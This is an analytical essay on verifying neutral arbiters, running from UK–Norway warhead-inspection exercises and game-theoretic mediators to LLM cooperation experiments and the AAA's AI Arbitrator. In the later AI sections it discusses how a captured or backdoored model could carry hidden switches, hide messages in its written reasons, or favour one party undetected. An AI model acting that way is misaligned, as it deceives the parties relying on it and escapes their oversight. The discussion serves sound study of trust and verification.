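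Between measurements, the inspectors relied on seals to show that nobody had opened the containers. The hosts supplied the seals and could easily replace them, so the inspectors added a blob of glitter glue, whose random pattern a host would struggle to copy. They photographed the pattern and later compared photographs on their own computers. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.

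Both teams said afterwards that they had high confidence in the result, despite what they called "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. They had only pretended to authenticate the equipment, all of which came from the host. They also had no measurement to show that the object was an Odin bomb, which the partners call the initialization problem. An unbroken chain of seals and green lights can show that the same object went through the whole process, but the object might have been a fake from the start.

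A second exercise, in December 2010, suggests that the first team's confidence depended partly on a helpful host. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012) describes how the organisers made this exercise more confrontational. Britain now played the host at its own Atomic Weapons Establishment, put security first, and gave the Norwegian inspectors little information about the building or the container. The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results, and doubted whether a barrier at the site would be safe from tampering.

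*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) distinguishes trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which comes from evidence. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts can mistake trust for confidence. Adversaries can rely only on confidence, because a host that planned to cheat would also have every reason to be friendly.

The partners built a second joint system in 2010, and a version that could measure plutonium was nearly complete by May 2011, according to Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*. The system checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold without revealing the exact ratio, which a host may want to keep secret. The partners tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on samples of known composition.

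They also wrote its software twice, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, which programmers can read fairly easily, but it needs a compiler, a complicated program that translates it into instructions for the processor. A compiler that had been tampered with could add instructions that aren't in the original. The other version is in assembly code, which is harder to read but needs much less translation. Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the device is a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

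### The advantage of handling the device last

Both sides will want to examine a device before it goes near a warhead, but whoever handles it last can undo the other's check. The host can tamper with it after the inspector's examination, and the inspector can add a recorder or a transmitter after the host's.

The host usually has this advantage, because the measurement takes place in its own building. It has another afterwards, because it may refuse to let the inspector open a device that has held secret data.

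Tolk warns that ordinary testing won't reveal a "hidden switch", a feature that makes a device work correctly in tests and give false results in real use. He recommends buying parts and compilers anonymously so that an adversary can't supply doctored ones. Tamper-indicating enclosures show whether anyone has opened the device since the last check, and a cryptographic comparison can often verify its software without opening the device.

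Tolk also recommends having engineers dismantle some randomly chosen devices in a trusted laboratory. For example, the host might supply ten devices, and the inspector would pick one at random for the inspection and dismantle some of the others. This example assumes that dismantling always exposes a doctored device, and that the host doctors whatever number gives it the best chance of cheating without being caught.

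| Devices dismantled | Devices the host doctors | Chance that the cheat works | Chance of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

The party in the first row of the acceptance table could tolerate a 20% chance of capture, so it should refuse if it can dismantle only one device and accept if it can dismantle three. Dismantling all nine spare devices lowers the host's chances only slightly more, but makes exposure much more likely. The inspector has to dismantle the devices before they measure anything secret, and its engineers have to be able to recognise a hidden switch, which they might not be able to do on a modern chip with billions of transistors.

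### Old chips and split supply

One solution is a chip simple enough to check completely. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier from an Apple IIe. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its whole circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors, so inspectors know exactly what an unaltered one looks like.

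The chip's age is also an advantage, because no one in the 1970s could have designed a hidden switch to defeat a warhead detector that didn't yet exist. But manufacturers still make the 6502, and a new chip could be a doctored copy. Kütt and Glaser therefore propose X-raying chips to compare them with the known design, or finding a way to confirm the chips' age.

Their device compares each item with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts the gamma rays into twelve energy bands and calculates

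χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

where M is the number of gamma rays counted in a band, T is the number in the template, and Σ means adding up the results for all twelve bands. If the template has 100 counts in a band and the item has 110, that band adds 1 to the total. If the item has 150, it adds 25. The item passes if the total is below a threshold that the two sides have negotiated. In tests, Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the scores clearly separated the two.

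The program takes up only about 4,000 bytes, but its running time would reveal how strongly the warhead radiates, because the prototype stops after counting 262,144 gamma rays. At 2,000 counts a second it takes about two minutes and eleven seconds, and at half that rate it takes twice as long. A version for real inspections could hide this by always showing the result after the same length of time.

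Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) propose another approach in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, and the inspector supplies the firmware, the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit for communicating with the user. The host can be confident that its own hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector can be confident that it runs the right calculation.

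This resembles Simmons's idea of letting each side trust its own part, but it protects the inspector less. A signature from the inspector's own unit is hard to forge whatever the host does. Firmware has to run on the host's hardware, so the inspector still needs some assurance that the hardware runs it correctly.

### Two warheads that cancel each other out

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Researchers at Princeton developed a way to do this with warheads. The host loads the detectors in advance with the exact opposite of the measurement a real warhead should produce. If the warhead is genuine, the loaded pattern and the measurement cancel out and leave only random noise. But the loaded pattern is secret, so the host has to keep the inspector away from the detectors and make the measurement itself.

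Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes an alternative called CONFIDANTE, which compares two objects directly. A single detector stands between them, inside a rotating cylinder. Wherever one half of the cylinder has an opening, the other has a solid piece.

In a simple example, each object has two spots, one emitting 3 units of radiation and the other 5. When the cylinder uncovers the weak spot on the first object, it uncovers the strong spot on the second, and the detector receives 3 + 5 = 8. After a turn it receives 5 + 3, which is also 8. If the second object's strong spot emitted only 4, the reading would change from 7 to 8 as the cylinder turned. A steady reading therefore means that the objects match. In this example the inspector learns the total but not how much each spot emits.

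Because the detector never records a secret pattern, the inspector can in principle run the measurement and watch the data live, which removes most of the advantage the host gets from handling the device last. Sandia tested the method with plutonium dioxide hemispheres at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Two identical hemispheres produced a steady reading, but two different objects did not.

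The method has a weakness for each side. The host risks revealing the objects' outlines if they are slightly misaligned. The inspector learns only that the two objects match, so one of them must be a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. Kütt and Glaser suggest choosing this reference warhead at random, while the inspector watches, from those mounted on missiles or other delivery systems. A state is unlikely to fill its working missiles with fakes just to deceive an inspector.

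Adversaries have not yet adopted any of these devices. Kütt and Glaser reviewed thirty years of work on information barriers and found none that a host would allow near a warhead and an inspector would also trust.

### Applying this to an AI arbiter

Simmons's signatures would work for an AI arbiter with little change. Both parties could sign the evidence, a fingerprint of the model's weights and the final ruling, so that neither could alter the record later. (Signatures can't show that the evidence was genuine to begin with, which is the initialization problem again.)

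A model is easier to check than a warhead detector in one respect. A fingerprint calculated from the weights shows whether two copies are identical, so the parties don't need to choose copies at random and take them apart. Hearing a case doesn't have to change the weights, so both sides can examine them again after a ruling. But whoever last handles the computer that runs the model could substitute a different model, and the parties would need hardware attestation to rule this out.

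Checking what the weights do is far harder. An engineer who checked one transistor a second could get through the 6502 in about 71 minutes. At that speed, checking a model with 100 billion weights would take more than 3,000 years. The engineer also knows what each transistor is supposed to do, whereas nobody knows what any single weight ought to be. Tolk's warning about hidden switches therefore applies fully to AI models, because the parties have to rely much more on testing. Training a model jointly would help prevent one-sided tampering, but neither side could fully understand the resulting model.

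The detectors also had one narrow task, and engineers could estimate their error rates by testing them on samples of known composition. Adversaries who disagree about a treaty or a contract have no comparable set of disputes with answers that both accept.

A narrow answer, such as a green or red light, also protects secrets because it reveals very little. But the loser of a dispute will want reasons, and written reasons could reveal what the winner told the arbiter in confidence. A captured model could also hide a message in the wording of its reasons, much as a spy could hide one in a signature. The parties could reduce these risks by asking only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a site had exceeded an agreed limit. But the loser would then have little more information than the Russian inspectors had from their green light.

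## Mediators and other commitment devices between AI agents

The parties to a dispute may be AI agents, programs that trade or negotiate for their owners. An agent can let another program choose its next move, or let its opponent read its code. Game theorists have studied both as commitment devices, which prevent or penalize breaking a promise. They usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain if they both kept a promise to cooperate, but each does better by breaking it.

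### Why both players defect

Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A should therefore defect whatever it expects B to do, and B faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because a player who believed the promise would still do better by defecting.

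### A mediator that moves for both players

The game can also include a mediator in the game theorist's sense. The mediator publishes its rule, and each player then either makes its own move or delegates it to the mediator. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
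| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B delegates. If A delegates too, it gets 2. If A defects, B is the only delegator, so the mediator defects for B and A gets 1. If A cooperates without delegating, the mediator still defects for B and A gets nothing. A therefore does best by delegating, and the same is true of B when A delegates. Since neither can gain by backing out alone, game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium.

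Delegating is also safe. If B defects, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, and if B cooperates, A gets 3 either way. The two players also can't both do better by agreeing on another pair of moves, since no cell in the table gives both more than 2. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies this stricter kind of stability, in which no group of players can gain by deserting the mediator together.

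The mediator can't force anyone to use it. Its only power is that the players can rely on it to keep its promises, as Tennenholtz explains in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008). He also describes a mediator that only promises payments. Two agents must each choose between a fast server, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same server, each gets half its value. The mediator promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first agent now does best on the fast server and the second does best on the slow one, so they choose different servers and the mediator never has to pay.

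Such promises can steer players for free only towards an outcome that is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so a mediator needs to make the players' moves for them.

It also matters who controls the mediator. If B had captured it, it could cooperate for A and defect for B when both delegated, leaving A with nothing and B with 3. Let q again be A's estimate of the chance of capture. If B delegates, A expects 2(1 − q) from delegating and 1 from defecting, so A should delegate only if q is at most 0.5. In Tennenholtz's own example, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection still gives 1, so A could tolerate a q of up to 0.75. A captured mediator could also cooperate for A when B defects without delegating, so delegating is no longer completely safe in that case.

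### Programs that read each other

Players can also commit themselves without a mediator if each can read the other's program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a setting in which each player submits a program to a computer, which runs them both. Because each program can read the other's text, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

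When both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects, so A can get at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its program. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea, which Tennenholtz later formalized, to a 1988 article by Howard.

Tennenholtz proves a more general result for games with any number of players. Programs of this kind can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to if they all tried. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Each program plays its agreed part if all the programs' texts match, and punishes any player whose text is different.

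This includes some very unequal bargains. For example, the programs could have A always cooperate and B cooperate only 60% of the time. A would then get 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and B would get 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. A has no reason to withdraw, since it would get at most 1 by doing so. Reading each other's code lets the programs enforce a bargain, but the players still have to negotiate a fair one.

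The method is also brittle, because one extra space makes two programs different texts even if they do the same thing. Programs that predict each other's behaviour instead of comparing texts can run forever, each waiting for the other's result. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a simple language without loops, in which every program must finish.

Large AI models make the problem harder. Rivals will normally use different models, so a simple comparison will fail, and neither side can predict how the other's model will behave by reading its weights. Agents with different models could still agree to let one short program decide for both, which amounts to appointing a mediator.

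### Six models, four dilemmas and four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would use mediators and other commitment devices. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. By late 2026, these were no longer among the strongest models. The researchers told each agent to earn as many points as it could for itself.

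The agents played four games.

- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs given above.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and both receive the lower price. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. It pays to undercut a rival slightly, so perfectly rational players end up at $2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. If they invest and share, each gets 10. If the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.
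- In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half and the players divide it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it put in.

The agents played each game once with no mechanism, and then with each of four mechanisms. The first was repetition, in which the same players faced an 80% chance of another round after each one. The second was reputation, in which partners changed but could see one another's records. One version showed only how a partner had behaved, and another also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The third was mediation, and the fourth was a contract that made payments between players depend on what they did.

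A simple contract for the prisoner's dilemma might require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. If the other player defected, cooperating would bring 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting would bring 1 because the two payments would cancel. Both players should therefore cooperate, provided someone can collect the payment.

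The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent could then decide whether to use the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract.

Tewolde and colleagues ran every pairing of models, or every trio in the public goods game, three times. Reputation required changing partners, so it had a different set-up. In total, the models made more than 50,000 decisions. To combine results across games, the researchers put the payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

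| Mechanism | Average with all six models | Average after simulated selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others exploited it. In theory, all the mechanisms can sustain full cooperation (for reputation, this applies to the version with longer records), so the researchers were surprised by how much the results varied. Agents cooperated less when they were given more information about a partner's past.

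The selection figures come from a simulation in which all the models start with an equal share of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, models that score above average gain share and the rest lose it. The models don't learn, so the score of 1.00 for mediation means that models that used the mediator well displaced those that didn't. GPT-4o scored only 0.25 against the final population. With no mechanism, selection removed the cooperators.

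Under mediation, the agents that did best for themselves were also the ones that cooperated, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that competition will produce ruthless agents. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, because an agent that expects everyone else to refuse the mediator gains nothing by accepting it. Selection among six models that already understood the game fairly well is little evidence of what would happen in a population that starts out refusing the mediator.

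### How good the proposed mediators were

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, Qwen's in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

With three players, the mediator should defect unless all three delegate. If all three do, each gets 1.5, while a player who withdraws and keeps its unit gets only 1. An easy mistake is to have the mediator cooperate for its delegators whenever at least two players delegate. A player who withdraws then gets 2, because the mediator goes on contributing for the others.

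In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediation in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. One good proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate, so a weak designer did little harm as long as it could recognise someone else's better design.

Agents decided separately whether to approve a mediator and whether to use it, and the weaker models often got the second decision wrong. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Agents accepted winning contracts more reliably, and once they had, the right move was easy to see. This explains why contracts did better than mediation before selection.

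Contracts divided the gains less evenly, however. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. A mechanism can raise the total payoff and still leave one party with a poor deal, as in the unequal program equilibrium.

### What the agents could take for granted

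The mediator's rule in these experiments was public and certain to be carried out, so every agent knew in advance what the mediator would do in each situation. No agent had any reason to suspect a hidden clause, which means q was zero throughout.

The agents' written reasoning fits this. Another model sorted their reasons into fifteen types, and the most common under mediation and contracts were self-interest and the search for an equilibrium. Trust came up often under repetition and reputation but hardly ever under mediation, presumably because there was nothing to distrust. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents would still delegate if they thought there was, say, a 30% chance that another player controlled the mediator. The calculation above implies they should, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone could test whether they do by telling the agents that the mediator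 will sometimes break its rule.

The mediator also only counted the delegators and looked up a move, without hearing evidence or deciding who had broken an agreement. An agent can check a rule that simple completely before voting for it, but it can't check an AI model's weights in the same way. Even then, adversaries would need proof that the published rule was the one being run, which sealed hardware might supply.

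### Two AIs that build a third

If neither side will accept a mediator that someone else has built, they could build one together. Wei Dai proposed this for AI systems in 2009 in *An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation*, extending an idea of Tim Freeman's. Freeman had suggested a way for one AI to prove to another what program it was running. The first AI would agree to be replaced by a new machine, and both AIs would watch the construction to make sure the machine ran the stated program. The first AI would then hand over its resources to the new machine and shut down.

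Dai pointed out that two AIs could use the same process to merge. They would bargain until they agreed on a program to make decisions for both of them, then build a machine to run it while each watched for tampering. Both would then transfer their resources to the machine and shut down. Dai called the technology "secure joint construction".

If both sides handed everything they owned to an arbiter they had built together, this would solve the compliance problem, because the loser would have no means left to defy a decision. Britain and Norway built a warhead detector together, a more modest human example of joint construction, but either country could walk away afterwards.

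The most obvious danger is that one AI hands over its resources and the other doesn't. Dai proposed programming the new machine to handle this case. If only one AI transfers its resources, the machine behaves exactly as that AI would have done alone. It carries out the joint plan only if both transfer. An AI therefore loses nothing by going first, just as a player loses nothing by delegating to the mediator when the other player defects.

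Commenters raised several objections. One asked for a precise model in which two simple programs could carry out a secure construction without merely checking that their texts matched. This is hard because no general method can determine a program's behavior from its code. Dai replied with a game in which a trusted service builds one machine for each distinct program the players submit. The players can then transfer their resources to a machine, which makes their moves. In one equilibrium, all the players submit the same program and transfer everything to its machine.

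That reply clarifies the logic but assumes a service that always builds what it is told to build. The original proposal needed no such service, because the two AIs would watch the construction themselves. They might not spot every trick, a problem the warhead inspectors also faced, and Dai accepted that the proposal assumed the necessary technology.

Other commenters doubted that merging added anything. If two AIs can make enforceable promises about the code they will run, they can get the same result while remaining separate. One also noted that merging might be impractical for AIs that were physically far apart. Dai thought that a single machine made it easier to see how the transfer could be safe, since two separate machines would also have to coordinate.

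Another objection was that the proposal left out bargaining. The AIs might never agree on a program, or might agree on one that was bad for them. Dai treated this as a separate problem and said the proposal was meant to replace courts, which enforce agreements people have already made. This seems a fair reply, though it means joint construction can't help two parties who disagree about what the rules should be.

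*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to this idea. It suggests that two advanced AIs could oversee the construction of a third that both trusted. It argues that humans could not join in, because they probably couldn't design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

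The passage is about machines far more capable than people, but two governments training a model together today would face a milder form of the same problem, since neither could fully understand it.

### When bias makes a mediator more believable

The third party described so far is useful only if it is neutral, but some political scientists argue that diplomatic mediators can do better if they favour one side.

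*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) begins with two crises. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US secretary of state Alexander Haig tried to persuade Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight to retake the islands. The junta's leader, General Galtieri, replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević gave way.

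Kydd argues that Serbia believed the warning because Russia was on its side, whereas Argentina knew that the United States sympathised with Britain. A friend of Britain would want Argentina to withdraw, so it would say that Britain was ready to fight even if it wasn't.

A neutral mediator also has trouble being believed. If it cares only about peace, it will want both sides to moderate their demands, so it has a reason to tell each that the other is ready to fight, whether or not that is true. Each side knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator that shares some of the listener's interests is more believable, because it would have encouraged a larger demand if it had thought the other side would give in.

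Suppose, for example, that A and B are dividing $100. A can demand $60 or $40, and B always accepts the smaller demand. The larger demand leads to war 10% of the time if B is weak and 70% if B is determined. The mediator knows which type B is more likely to be and advises A. The mediator loses 30 points if there is a war and gains m points for each dollar A receives, counting A's share after a war as $40.

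A mediator with m = 0 cares only about peace. If B is weak and the mediator says so, A demands $60 and the mediator expects to lose 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. If it lies and says that B is determined, A demands $40 and the mediator loses nothing. With m = 1, the mediator expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (40 − 30) = 55 points from telling the truth and only 40 from lying.

| Mediator's bias towards A | Advice if B is weak | Advice if B is determined | Can A rely on it? |
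| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 0 | "B will fight" (a lie) | "B will fight" | No |
| m = 1 | "B will give way" | "B will fight" | Yes |
| m = 5 | "B will give way" | "B will give way" (a lie) | No |

The last row shows why a mediator can also be too biased. With m = 5, it prefers the larger demand so strongly that it will risk a war A would rather avoid. In this example, the mediator is honest in both cases if m is between about 0.17 and 3.5.

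B may accept a mediator that favours A, because only such a mediator can convince A that B is serious. Kydd says NATO wanted Russia involved for this reason. A weak B has more to fear from honest advice, but it may still accept the mediator if refusing would look weak.

Mediation of this kind doesn't always make war less likely. A credible mediator sometimes tells A that B is weak, which encourages A to take a risk if it would otherwise have made a generous offer. Kydd finds that the mediator helps most when A is confident and would otherwise have conceded little.

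The historical evidence is thin. Milošević had also been under NATO bombardment for weeks, whereas Galtieri had only seen Britain send a fleet. But Kydd's reasoning doesn't depend on the two cases. It implies that the parties would have good reason to discount warnings from any AI mediator whose developer has trained it to prevent conflict above all else.

### How a mediator can match an arbitrator

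Hörner and colleagues assume that the third party is unbiased, and their mediator prevents war as often as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. They reconcile the assumption of no bias with Kydd's work by pointing to where the mediator's information comes from. Kydd's mediator has its own knowledge of one side and must persuade the other to believe it, while theirs knows only what the parties confide.

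Their formulas apply, for example, to a dispute over $100 in which war destroys $30. Suppose each party is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. In a war, a strong party always beats a weak one and takes the remaining $70, while equally matched parties expect $35 each.

| | Arbitrator who can enforce | Mediator who only recommends | Direct talks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
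| Two weak parties | $50 each | $50 each | $50 each |
| Strong against weak | $62.50 and $37.50 | $70 and $30 (62.5% of the time) or $50 each (37.5%) | $70 and $30 |
| Two strong parties | $50 each half the time, otherwise war | $50 each half the time, otherwise war | $50 each one time in five, otherwise war |
| Overall chance of war | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20% |

The third party leaves some disputes between two strong parties unsettled to discourage weak parties from pretending to be strong. Direct talks need an even harsher penalty for pretending, because a strong party that learns its opponent is weak will insist on $70.

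An arbitrator can make the strong party take $62.50. A mediator can't force it to accept, but can offer it $70 in some cases and $50 in others, for the same average. A strong party offered $50 doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak, but the chance that it is weak is 3/7. Fighting is therefore worth 3/7 × $70 + 4/7 × $35 = $50, the same as the mediator's offer, so the strong party has no reason to refuse.

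The scheme is fragile because a strong party offered $50 is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak party in ten pretended to be strong, fighting would be worth about $50.28 to the strong party, so it should refuse the offer.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory on people. Some pairs of subjects sent messages to each other. Others sent them to a computer that followed the optimal rule, which the researchers had announced to everyone. People were more honest with the computer about being weak, as the theory predicts, but they reached peaceful settlements no more often than the pairs who messaged each other directly.

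The fragility just described partly explains this. People also made choices that each lowered their own payoffs very little but together led to considerably more conflict. The researchers made the mediator as trustworthy as they could, with a public rule and no interest in the result, but this still wasn't enough. AI agents might stick more closely to the equilibrium, as the stronger models did in CoopEval, but CoopEval used much simpler games in which the agents had no private information to lie about.

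A computer has one advantage here, since it will quit whenever its rule requires it, while a human mediator who wants peace will be tempted to try again. Hörner and colleagues find that the parties would not agree to use an arbitrator who could not commit to quitting.

### Why a binding ruling still needs a neutral arbiter

Kydd's argument applies to advice. Milošević could have ignored Chernomyrdin, whose bias mattered only because it made Milošević willing to listen. An arbiter doesn't need to persuade the loser that its ruling is wise, because the ruling is binding. An arbiter's bias therefore only benefits one party at the other's expense.

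The bias that makes a mediator credible must also favour the party receiving the advice. A ruling goes to both parties, and a third party can't favour both on a single issue. If it leans towards A, A may trust it more, but B's estimate of q goes up.

Biased AI systems still have a use. Each party could consult its own for a frank warning when its case is weak. A government might believe its own model's prediction that it will lose, even after dismissing the same prediction from its rival's model. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has a similar mix of partisan and neutral members.

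The result on mediators and arbitrators offers another way to reduce the danger. Adversaries who doubt an AI's neutrality could begin by letting it only recommend terms, so that a party that suspects a recommendation is biased can refuse it and fall back on its outside option.

But a party that refuses can't take back what it has already told the mediator. The mediator in the example works because a weak party can admit its weakness without the strong party finding out. If the strong party had captured the mediator, it would learn the truth every time and hold out for $70. The weak party would then get $30 instead of the $37.50 it had expected on average, and it might never find out why.

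## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Companies with a contract dispute can already have an AI read the evidence and draft the ruling, a much harder job than that of the mediators in CoopEval, which only had to look up a move in a published rule. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit organisation that has run arbitrations since 1926, launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system at first took only two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses. A human arbitrator reviews and signs every award.

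### One case from filing to award

Suppose a subcontractor claims $100,000 from a builder, who replies that the work was defective. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files a short account of the dispute and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses, the subcontractor gets the $2,500 back. If their contract already sends disputes to the association, the case then goes to ordinary arbitration.

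By agreeing, both sides consent to let the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues as an award. (The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the launch version, mentioned reviewing and validating the decision but not revising it.)

The subcontractor then uploads its arguments and evidence, the builder responds, and the subcontractor replies, with ten business days for each step. A counterclaim costs the builder another $2,500 and adds a fourth round. If the builder sends nothing, the case goes ahead anyway.

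The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can correct the summaries. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI next writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties comment on it. The human arbitrator then edits the AI's statement of the issues, the AI analyses them, the human comments on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award.

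The parties never see the analysis or the draft. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. After that, the loser can ask only for corrections to clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

Letting the parties correct the summaries is a good safeguard against honest mistakes. If the AI misreads an invoice or leaves out the builder's photographs, the builder will notice. But the builder can't see how much weight the AI later gives the photographs, and a biased model could summarise both sides perfectly and still favour one.

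The software also picks, from the association's national roster, the human who will check its work. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association will remove that person, but the software picks the replacement too. This hardly matters in a dispute over drywall, but a party that suspected the software would much prefer to have the reviewer chosen by lot, which is how the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal assigns its cases.

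### How the association built and tested it

The association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Construction lawyers and arbitrators tried successive versions and gave feedback. The system runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, which quotes an article in The Verge. A suspicious party therefore has to consider whether it trusts the association, QuantumBlack and OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its leading models secret.

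In a talk to the UN's trade-law commission, the association's technology chief, Diana Didia, described how it governs the system. According to the slides, the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), the association evaluates the system against completed cases before launch and continues to monitor it afterward, partly through the edits that human arbitrators make. The association can slow or pause the system's expansion. Its benchmark is "human parity", meaning performance as good as a human arbitrator's, rather than perfection.

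Human parity is a sensible standard for accuracy, but it can hide favouritism. Suppose builders won 50 of 100 completed cases and subcontractors won the other 50. One model gets ten of each side's wins wrong. Another gets every builder's win right but 20 of the subcontractors' wins wrong. Both agree with the human arbitrators 80% of the time, but no subcontractor should accept the second model. Past awards may also favour one side, and a model trained to match them would learn to do the same. A neutrality audit therefore has to test for favouritism separately from accuracy.

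The rules also let the association or the human arbitrator "review or direct the AI as needed" during a case. This reassures most customers because someone can step in if the software goes wrong, but in a dispute between enemies it would give either side an obvious way to take control of the arbiter.

The rules in force when a party files govern the whole case, but they don't require the software to stay the same. By late 2026 the association had reached release 1.6. Parties who had tested one release would want a promise that the same model, with the same instructions, would decide their dispute.

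In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to give a single party a non-binding, simulated decision on a construction dispute. By the end of the year, the AI Arbitrator itself also took commercial cases, still with two parties and no witnesses.

The simulator could help parties settle. If each side privately expects to win, a discouraging forecast may bring their demands close enough for a deal, although a forecast based on only one side's papers will probably be too favorable to that side. The builder could also test a dozen versions of its argument on the simulator and submit the one that did best, which it couldn't do with a human arbitrator.

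### Use, cost and speed

The AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, four months after its launch, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm says this is partly because both sides must consent.

All the savings figures come from the American Arbitration Association, which advertises awards 20–25% sooner and 35–45% cheaper than ordinary documents-only arbitration. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same numbers in October 2025, three weeks before the launch, and credited them to "early testing". The figures therefore began as results from trials rather than from paying customers.

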